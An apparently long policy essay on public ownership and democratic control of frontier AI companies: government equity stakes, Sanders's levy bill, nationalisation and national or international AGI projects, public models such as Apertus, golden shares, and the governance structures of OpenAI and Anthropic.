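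Norway's approach would remove most of the conflict. The United States could tax AI companies in cash and use the money to buy shares in thousands of businesses around the world. Such a fund would pay out less than direct stakes in AI companies if those companies greatly outperformed other businesses, and it would give the public almost no influence over them.

### Favours and rescues

Bearer-Friend and Polcz want public ownership but strongly oppose a donated stake. They call it a bribe to stall regulation and say Americans may never learn what the company got in return. There is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for anything in return. But the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour.

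Altman has argued that giving the public a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Inviting every large developer to give shares would make it harder for one of them to buy special treatment, but only if they all gave on the same terms. A developer that refused might fear slower approvals, and a smaller rival with no stake to offer could have to compete against companies the government partly owned. Zuckerman argues that a fund may mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

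A law that applied the same percentage and terms to every company would address much of this, and would be harder for a later president to cancel than a private contract. Axios expects that a deal with the AI developers would need an act of Congress in any case, since the government acquired its Intel shares under an existing law on chip subsidies.

The other worry is that a government with shares in a failing company will rescue it to protect its investment. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to save an AI company from insolvency. Congress could still use other money, and the pressure to do so would be intense if the public owned half of every large AI company. A 5 percent stake would add much less pressure, since a rescue could easily cost more than the shares were worth.

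Avi-Yonah thinks critics exaggerate the risk of losses, because the government can hold its shares until the price recovers. He cites General Motors, rescued in 2009, as a case where the government could sell at a gain, but the Treasury lost about $11 billion on it.

### Whether Congress can take the shares

Critics of the Sanders bill describe its levy as "seizing property" (Reason, 2026). Under the US Constitution the government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax. The bill therefore depends on whether courts accept a demand for half of a company's shares as a tax.

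Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that Congress can collect a tax in shares. They rely on a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds.

A later case makes this less certain. In 2015 the Court ruled that the government could not take part of raisin growers' crop without paying for it. The Court held that the oyster ruling, which the government had cited, did not apply, partly because wild oysters belonged to Maryland until the state let people harvest them. AI companies' shares have never belonged to the government. This may be why the bill's findings declare AI a public resource, though a court need not agree.

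Courts might also regard the levy as a tax on property, whatever the bill calls it. The Constitution requires Congress to divide some property taxes among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies based mostly in California and Washington state. Supporters would answer that the bill taxes a business activity, and the Supreme Court has upheld such taxes on corporations since 1911.

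If a company gives shares to the government, the question of compensation doesn't arise, but existing shareholders still bear a cost. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each. If it issues about 5.3 new ones and gives them to the government, the government owns 5 percent and every share is worth about $9.50. The loss falls on investors, employees with shares and, in OpenAI's case, its foundation. The foundation would bear roughly a quarter of it, so part of the gift would come from a charity that already has a public purpose.

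### The cost of new investment

Analysts quoted by The Center Square predict that the Sanders bill would drive AI companies offshore. But under the bill, a company that moved its legal home abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders held more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. Collecting shares from a company that started abroad would be much harder, and some founders might start their next company there.

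Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect existing shareholders to bear most of the cost, because the tax dilutes their holdings. This is a fair reply for investments that companies have already made, since they won't dismantle a data centre just because the Treasury now owns half of it.

But whenever a covered company issued more shares, including to its employees, the Treasury would get an equal number free, so the levy is not really a one-time tax. For example, a company might be worth $1 billion, with the Treasury and private shareholders owning $500 million each. If it sold $100 million of new shares to build a data centre worth exactly what it cost, the company would then be worth $1.1 billion. The Treasury would own $550 million of that and the new investors $100 million. The original private shareholders would be left with $450 million, so they would have lost $50 million even though the project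 broke even.

The data centre would have to be worth $200 million, twice its cost, for those shareholders to be no worse off. Profitable companies such as Nvidia and Google could avoid the problem by investing their own earnings, and others could borrow. Young AI companies that depend on selling shares would suffer most, which conflicts with fair competition, one of the bill's stated goals.

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, yet they still drill, largely because the state also covers much of the cost of exploration through tax deductions and refunds. Sanders could borrow this idea by having the fund pay for new shares like any other investor. The data centre would then only have to be worth more than it cost. But the fund would need cash, and residents would receive less in years when companies raised a lot of money.

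### Income without a say

Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the voluntary talks to produce either non-voting shares or a revenue-sharing contract. Non-voting shares are reasonable if the goal is to spread income. An American with an ordinary pension fund has no say over Nvidia's chips either, and regulators can set safety rules without owning shares. But it is misleading for a company or politician to present non-voting shares as public control.

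Avi-Yonah thinks even the professors' original plan gives the public too little power. He wants the government to have a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions no matter how small the stake. The United States has had one in US Steel since Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. It covers decisions such as closing plants and moving the headquarters. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop work at an Illinois plant after the administration objected. A golden share in an AI company could cover the release of a model or the sale of the company to a foreign buyer, but it would not bring in any income.

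Sanders would give the public both income and votes, but the commission may not use its votes in competing companies in a way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. This restriction is meant to stop a common owner from raising prices across the industry, but it has no exception for safety. If the commission made OpenAI, Anthropic and Google delay their next models together, a court could find that it had coordinated their competition. The commission could clearly vote to slow down one developer, but that developer's rivals could then overtake it.

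## State-run and publicly built AI

A government that owned half of every large AI company would still share decisions with private investors. Some proposals would have the state own the developers outright or build AI itself. Others would let it direct private companies without holding any shares. People call several of these ideas nationalisation, which strictly means transferring a company, or control of it, from private owners to the state. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, points out that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies.

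| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who pays | Who decides on release | What happens to private rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyout of existing companies | The state | Taxpayers | Officials or directors they appoint | They continue unless the state buys them too |
| One national project | A joint venture tied to the government | Mostly Congress | A government chain of command | They merge into the project |
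| Soft nationalisation | The company | Shareholders and customers | The company, within limits that officials set | They continue under similar pressure |
| International consortium | Member countries and investors | Members and investors | Members, by weighted vote | Members ban frontier training outside the project |
| Public AI | A public body | Taxpayers | The public body | They continue, perhaps under stricter rules |

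The last column matters for safety. If the state bought only OpenAI, it could keep a dangerous OpenAI model off the market, but Anthropic or Google could still release one just as dangerous.

### Calls for a takeover

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the left that oligarchs should not control a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. Ackerman adds that outsiders cannot tell whether developers who warn of human extinction mean it or are promoting their shares. That is a good argument for inspectors, who could investigate this without public ownership. Ackerman is less fair in accusing Anthropic of wanting to let a model kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. Under a draft bill Anthropic supports, that number is the threshold at which regulators could block a model, and it does not make smaller harms legal.

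On the right, President Trump has talked about a partnership rather than a takeover. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told reporters in June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting government stakes in companies. However, a minority stake that gives the government no control is not nationalisation.

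Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or even state ownership. This is true, but it doesn't show that such calls are always wrong. For example, the US government has kept nuclear weapons under its own control since 1945, and few people want to privatise them.

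Buying all of Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $2.05 trillion at the valuations given earlier. If the government borrowed that at 4.5 percent, it would pay about $92 billion a year in interest, and Google, Meta and SpaceX would still be privately owned.

### One national project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a national AI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

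He expects a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems, to persuade Washington that AI is a decisive military technology. In his scenario, the leading laboratories then merge, more or less "voluntarily", Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, in which the state might not own the resulting AI. The companies would work with the government much as Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. They could sell civilian versions once the danger had passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He concedes that this would be an unusual degree of private involvement in a weapon of mass destruction, since companies are allowed to make parts of a nuclear weapon but never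 to possess a finished one.

The frightening demonstrations Aschenbrenner predicted have arrived roughly on time, but the merger he predicted hasn't happened. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and still competes with OpenAI. His timetable has about two years left, but so far the government has preferred to give orders to separate companies.

Others support a national project mainly because they fear theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, a laboratory's own caution offers limited protection, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. The paper also notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

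*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats government control as a scenario to prepare for and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous. Preparing is sensible even for people who oppose government control, because a government that took over during a crisis would have little time to design safeguards.

### Direction without ownership

In soft nationalisation, the state directs a private company through contracts, orders, security rules or licences. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* describes it as an escalating series of policies. Officials might start by inspecting a company and testing its models early. They could then require security clearances for its researchers and permits for its largest training runs, and eventually choose some of its directors.

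If the government classified a company's training methods, vetted its 300 leading researchers and could veto any customer, investors would still own every share and take the profit or loss. But the company would need the government's permission to publish its methods, hire a foreign researcher or sell to a foreign bank.

The line between soft nationalisation and ordinary regulation is blurred. A law that sets the same safety test for every developer is regulation, but when officials steer a particular company's work towards the government's own aims, that starts to look like soft nationalisation.

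The events of 2026 fit this description better than they fit a national project. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI limited a model to approved customers after the government merely asked. Such measures spare the government from having to buy out a company or run a laboratory. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the Trump administration's interventions across the economy as a single, evolving pattern.

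Soft nationalisation makes it hard to know whom to blame. If a model caused a disaster after officials had cleared it, the company could cite the clearance and the officials could blame the company's engineers. A minister who ran a state laboratory would find it harder to avoid blame. Responsibility is hardest to assign when officials make informal requests, because the public may never learn about them.

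### A project shared by several countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed plan for an international consortium, including a draft treaty. Forethought is a research group that studies how societies could handle very advanced AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop the models, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training anywhere else.

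The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that agreed not to train frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries would vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block any decision, but it would need five other founders to agree before a model could be released.

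The founders' consent may be a more important safeguard than the vote count. If private investors bought the whole 23 percent and their shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, slightly more than two-thirds.

A country might also ignore the rules once it had a powerful model. Forethought would therefore put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to a kill switch. It would also split the encrypted model among the founders, if the encryption is technically feasible. Even with encryption, American troops could seize the data centres in the United States, and the other founders would have to notice and use the kill switch in time.

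The plan copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed the support of members holding another 12.5 percent. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Under a new agreement in 1973, the United States accepted a 40 percent cap on its share of the votes.

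Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share a valuable technology and later give up some control. But countries had time to renegotiate because satellites did not threaten to make one of them permanently dominant. The draft AGI treaty gives countries up to five years after AGI arrives to agree on permanent terms. If AI advances as fast as Forethought fears, the country with the most control could by then have little reason to bargain.

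### Public models beside private ones

Public AI means models or computing capacity that public bodies build, own and run. It does not require private owners to give up their companies. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that the US government should build its own data centres, organise public data, hire technical staff and train models, while private developers continue to operate.

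They would combine this with rules like those for public utilities. American law once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railway could overcharge rival mines. A similar rule for AI could separate chipmaking, cloud computing and model development. Google does all three, so it might have to split up. Another rule would make cloud companies serve all customers on equal terms.

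A public model would give the government an alternative if a supplier raised its prices or refused a job. Building one would also train officials to judge what private companies were selling. But it wouldn't stop a private company from releasing something dangerous, so it cannot replace safety rules.

Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) examines AI efforts by nine governments, including those of India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. It sorts them into four approaches: outsourcing the work, collaborating through networks, fusing state and corporate power, and building true public options. Sitaraman, a co-author, notes that each has drawbacks, such as greater dependence on companies or a need for more expertise within government.

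Switzerland's Apertus is one of the clearest examples of a public model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, far more than most companies disclose. Taylor and Tan say in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that a nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, offers worldwide access to Apertus through the web.

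The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the threshold in the three state laws. Renting the chips for a run of that size would have cost perhaps $10 million to $20 million in 2025, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

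Apertus is useful for research and for governments that want a model they can inspect, but it was never close to the frontier. The table shows a similar gap in hardware. (The chips are of different generations, so the numbers are only a rough comparison.)

| System | Who provides it | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | British government | About 5,400 |
| Alps, which trained Apertus | Swiss government | More than 10,000 |
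| JUPITER | Germany and the European Union | About 24,000 |
| Solstice, announced in October 2025 | US Department of Energy, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 planned |
| Colossus | xAI | About 200,000 in 2025 |

American public computing depends heavily on the companies it might compete with. A federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time. The programme began as a pilot in 2024 with contributions that included $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that such a programme is not truly public.

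The Department of Energy's FASST programme, meant to apply its supercomputers and data to AI, had a budget request of $455 million for 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects that year, much of it for AI, or about $455 million every ten hours.

Smaller countries could pool their money. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* proposes joint action modelled on the European aircraft maker, because national laboratories have too little money and pay too little to grow on their own. Airbus is an encouraging precedent, but governments supported it for decades before it matched Boeing, and airliners change much more slowly than AI models.

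The speed of change also makes public AI hard to plan. Drawing on experience in AI infrastructure, Lockwood (2024) writes in *A critique of the call for public AI* that policy papers often rely on ideas six months out of date. A government that takes two years to buy chips would keep having this problem. The problem is less serious if the model only needs to be cheap, open and good enough for a tax office.

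### The argument for state ownership

Supporters of state ownership first point to the incentives of private companies. A company that delays a model for three months of safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner thinks competition could push every laboratory to race through the most dangerous period, when AI begins to improve itself. This is plausible, but companies also lose customers when their products fail. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also points out that rivals can compete to look safer.

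If an AI system helps someone start an epidemic, most victims will have had no dealings with the company that made it. This is a strong reason for the public to decide which risks are acceptable, but that doesn't require public ownership of the laboratory. Most American nuclear power plants are privately owned, and a federal commission can still shut them down.

The claim that rules cannot keep up with AI is a stronger argument for public ownership. Aschenbrenner expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must make life-or-death decisions from ambiguous data. He thinks that would be closer to fighting a war than to writing safety standards. Congress has been slow and still has not passed a law on frontier models. But in June the executive branch stopped two Anthropic models three days after their release, so a government can act quickly without ownership, though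 it may lack the expertise to act well.

Even if all three claims are true, the argument also assumes that the state would make better decisions than a regulated company. Sitaraman and Pascal give reasons to think so for the most dangerous models. They argue that officials would first encounter such a model in a closed, classified facility, would not need to sell it, and have decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. Officials would also answer to Congress. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

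### What a state monopoly could get wrong

A single project would end the race between American companies, but it could intensify the race with China, which might respond by merging its own laboratories and trying harder to steal the American model. Forethought's 2024 analysis adds that pausing would be politically difficult for a project set up to beat China, even with a comfortable lead. Pooling American computing power could increase the country's lead, but bureaucracy could shrink it.

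The greatest danger is that the people who controlled the project would have no rival. At present, OpenAI's engineers can examine Anthropic's claims, and a customer turned away by one company can try another. In a single project, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice that somebody had secretly trained the model to obey a faction or a president. Forethought therefore concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good. Forethought is more hopeful about its later international plan, mainly because other countries would insist on checks.

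Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He would rather trust those institutions than a chief executive. His point about companies is fair, but he assumes the institutions would work the same way after AI had replaced many of the people who can refuse such orders. A government that owned the model could also need less cooperation from private citizens than any government before it.

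Secrecy makes oversight harder still. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project until he became president in April 1945, four months before the bombs fell on Japan. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to approve the funding and the Senate to confirm key officials, which would help. But few legislators could judge a classified training run, and most of the scientists able to do so would work for the project.

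Secrecy also does not guarantee security. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. In 2017 criminals and foreign states used hacking tools stolen from America's National Security Agency. The government probably protects secrets better than most technology companies do, but a single AI project would also be a more valuable target.

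The record of state enterprises is mixed. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, with the help of private contractors such as DuPont. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a public programme to build intelligent computers, ran from 1982 to 1992 and lost its purpose as ordinary commercial machines improved. The US government formed the railway Conrail from bankrupt companies in 1976 and put about $7 billion into it. Conrail was making a profit by the time the government sold it in 1987, and the government got back about $1.9 billion.

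These cases suggest that states do best with a fixed technical goal and a nearly unlimited budget. A state project might suit the task of preventing one dangerous model from spreading, but it would not suit improving a product every few months for a billion users. Pay is another difficulty, since most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 and leading AI researchers can earn millions. Contractors can pay more, which is one reason even Aschenbrenner's national project would probably look like a company.

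### The legal routes to a takeover

Congress could pass a law to buy an AI company even if its owners refused to sell. It would have to compensate them, and courts usually set the amount at market value. A listed company has a share price, but the owners would argue that talk of a takeover had already lowered it. When Conrail took over the Penn Central railway's tracks and trains in 1976, the compensation dispute lasted more than four years and ended with a payment of about $2.1 billion.

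A president who acted alone would have a much weaker legal case. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

Officials often mention the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February. The act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and pay companies to expand production. The president's power to requisition property under the act lapsed in 1953, so the act is a poor tool for taking over a company.

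The government might still be able to demand a service. If the Pentagon ordered computing time from a cloud company, the company would probably have to fill that order before others and charge a normal price. A demand for a version of Claude without restrictions is harder to justify, because the rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could say that it sells no such product, and the Pentagon could answer that it only wanted different terms for an existing one. No court has settled the question.

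jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, observes that governments have mostly used the act to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during the COVID pandemic. AI companies increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, power turbines and huge amounts of hardware, so the act fits their data centres better than their research. In work listed in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Joel Dodge argues that the executive could use it to create a public cloud. That would avoid seizing a company, though Congress would still have to provide the money.

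Strict rules can also amount to a taking. The Nationalization of AI Labs describes the test from the Supreme Court's 1978 *Penn Central* decision, under which judges consider the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A short delay for safety tests would probably not count as a taking. An order to hand over a model's weights would be riskier for the government, because the Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. A company that won such a case might receive money instead of getting its secrets back.

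The US government can buy an AI company's offices, chips and model weights, but the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, so researchers who disliked their new employer could leave. The state would then own a model that was falling behind and have fewer people who knew how to improve it. This may be the strongest practical reason for any government to prefer a partnership to a seizure.

### What company leaders say

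Sam Altman wrote in March 2026 that it had long seemed to him "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Cassel in *Sam Altman wonders*. Cassel adds that Altman may not think this likely, and that he called instead for a close partnership between governments and AI companies.

When asked about OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement, Altman said the government had not threatened OpenAI to get it, but called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He also said OpenAI would refuse to carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because the Constitution forbids it. Anyone who wanted the government to build AGI would have to accept that the government would make that decision instead of OpenAI. OpenAI's June blueprint also falls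 well short of a government project, since it leaves the release of a model to the developer.

Amodei has become more cautious about the state. Sitaraman and Pascal cite a 2024 interview with him as an example of AI leaders saying that future models may be too powerful for private hands. In his June 2026 essay, he is as wary of governments as of companies. He suggests that companies separate power internally, as Anthropic tries to do with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He thinks the most powerful systems may need stricter measures, but does not say whether these could include state ownership.

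Countries would give up some authority over their own affairs in Forethought's consortium, but not in Amodei's proposed coalition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is closer to Forethought. He has suggested an international research project for AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN's member states own its accelerators and publish its results, but Google has not offered to transfer Gemini to a similar body.

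## What democratic control would require

Citizens can own an AI laboratory through their government and still have no say in what it builds. For control to be democratic, the public, or representatives it can vote out, must be able to do four things. They are easiest to see in a single decision, such as whether to release a new model:

- They can authorise the decision, either by voting on it or by setting rules that officials then apply.
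- They know enough to judge it, which includes seeing test results the developer might prefer to keep private.
- They can contest it before a court or another body that has to give an answer.
- They can reverse it, or replace the people who made it, before any harm becomes permanent.

A parliament needs to see a model's test results to make an informed decision about approving it, and the public needs a vote as well as access to those results to have any control over the decision. A developer can't undo the publication of a model's weights, so democratic control over that choice has to come beforehand.

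### Access, income and consultation

AI companies use the word "democratic" for several other things. OpenAI puts "democratization" first among its five principles and defines it as resisting the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". But much of its evidence is about access: ChatGPT has a free version, as many women as men use OpenAI's tools, and more users earn under $100,000 than over. Free access is valuable, but it gives users no more say over the model than Google's users have over its search rankings.

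Sharing a company's income is also different from democratic control. Anthropic said in October that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will give to charities and may help people who lose their jobs to AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fund's shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, so the fund has no say in how the company is normally run.

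Consultation lets people speak before a company decides. Amodei describes public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should". That concern can push legislators to act, but until they do, a company can listen to it without changing anything.

### Six arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Authorise | Know | Contest | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting public fund | No, its shares carry no votes | Little more than any investor learns | Only by outside pressure or an investor's lawsuit | No, selling the shares leaves the model in use |
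| Golden share | Yes, for the decisions it names | Only if its terms require disclosure | Only if a court can review the official's choice | Partly, since a veto can stop a decision but may not undo one |
| Regulator that can only advise | No, the developer decides | Yes, if someone publishes the findings | Weakly, since nobody has to act on the findings | No |
| Regulator that can block | Yes, through the law that sets its standards | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Yes, if citizens can appeal as well as companies | Yes, if it can withdraw a model already in use |
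| State-owned laboratory under a secretive executive | Only by electing the executive | No | Hardly, since outsiders don't know what to challenge | Officials can, but voters may never learn that they should |
| Citizens' assembly with binding powers | Yes, through a random sample of the public | Yes, if it hears evidence from all sides | Only if the law adds an appeal or a referendum | Yes, if it can meet again |

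Of the six options, the state-owned laboratory gives the government the most power but gives the public almost none. An advisory regulator, as CAISI would be under OpenAI's blueprint, at least tells people what they are objecting to. A regulator with blocking power is the best option for democratic control, but it needs a law that requires it to publish its reasons and allows appeals against its decisions.

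Legislators could also combine weak arrangements. An advisory regulator provides information but has no veto. Adding a golden share, which provides only a veto, would cover more of the conditions than either arrangement does alone.

### Golden shares

British governments kept golden shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s, and the state still has one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce, a defence supplier. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto model releases, foreign takeovers and the transfer of model weights abroad. Because the share pays no dividend, it would give the government no financial reason to be lenient about safety.

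How democratic a golden share is depends on who controls its powers. US Steel's charter gives them to President Trump or someone he designates, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments after he leaves office, with no role for Congress. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company took 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, but this gave Chinese citizens no say over ByteDance.

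A law could require the official to publish reasons for each veto and let the legislature overrule it. But the official could only block decisions, such as a release, and could not order the company to spend more on safety research.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body power over the company's board. At OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation has special rights to appoint and remove all the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. It owns about 26 percent of the company and has a right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years.

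The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring go ahead. When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

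The committee therefore has a power that CAISI would lack under OpenAI's blueprint. But the foundation's directors choose their own successors, and nearly all of them also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely supervising themselves. Under the conditions, OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board.

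Voters in Delaware and California elect their attorneys general, who can go to court if OpenAI's foundation neglects its mission. This is the closest the structure comes to public control, and it leaves out voters in the other 48 states. The conditions in the attorneys general's agreement with OpenAI may not last. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked them to change the agreement.

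The nonprofit board's power to remove people has been severely tested once. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but employees and investors could make that right too damaging to use. The safety committee's power to halt a release does not appear to have faced a comparable public test.

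### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
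| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders' share outvotes all Class A shares combined, so the founders choose those three. Any four of the seven founders can decide how their share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, it is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the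 founders' company for 90 days.

The trust's single share is designed like a golden share, but with private trustees in place of a minister. The public does not vote on who the trustees are. Anthropic's board picked the first ones in 2023, and since then trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal.

The trust has four members and one vacancy. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. A trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to avoid a fight with management, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient. A waiting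 period of a few years before trustees could take such jobs would weaken that incentive.

Others can overrule the trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the design, says large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the new structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them.

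There is a case for such an override, because trustees can make serious mistakes and somebody should be able to remove them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) argues that guardians who can defy investors may harm both the investors and the mission, as happened after Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's and left it with an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued sales there. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI companies, but the risk of serious mistakes by trustees remains. A court or an attorney general could hold the power to remove them, instead of people with shares or jobs at the company.

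The trust has appointed directors, but it went more than four months without using its right to a majority. Jay Kreps left the board in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was dangerous, they could advise against its release or replace directors, but unlike OpenAI's committee, they could not halt the release themselves. They are, however, more clearly separate from the board they oversee than OpenAI's foundation was at the start.

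An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has since disclosed more about the trust's structure, but there is still no known case of the trust forcing management to change course. The political scientist Sarah Kreps says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Refusing the Pentagon's demands in February was costly, but Amodei announced that decision himself, so it is better evidence of his resolve than of the trust's power.

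### Experiments in public input

Developers have also asked members of the public how AI should behave.

| Project | Participants | Their task | What became of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Propose and vote on rules for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a research model on them |
| OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs, 2023 | Ten teams with $100,000 each | Test ways to collect public views | OpenAI formed a team to continue the work |
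| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Discuss chatbots in small groups and question experts | Meta published the findings |
| Google DeepMind's mediation study, 2024 | More than 5,000 people in Britain | Judge statements written to express a group's shared view | Research only |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Rank AI answers to difficult requests | OpenAI changed some of its rules |

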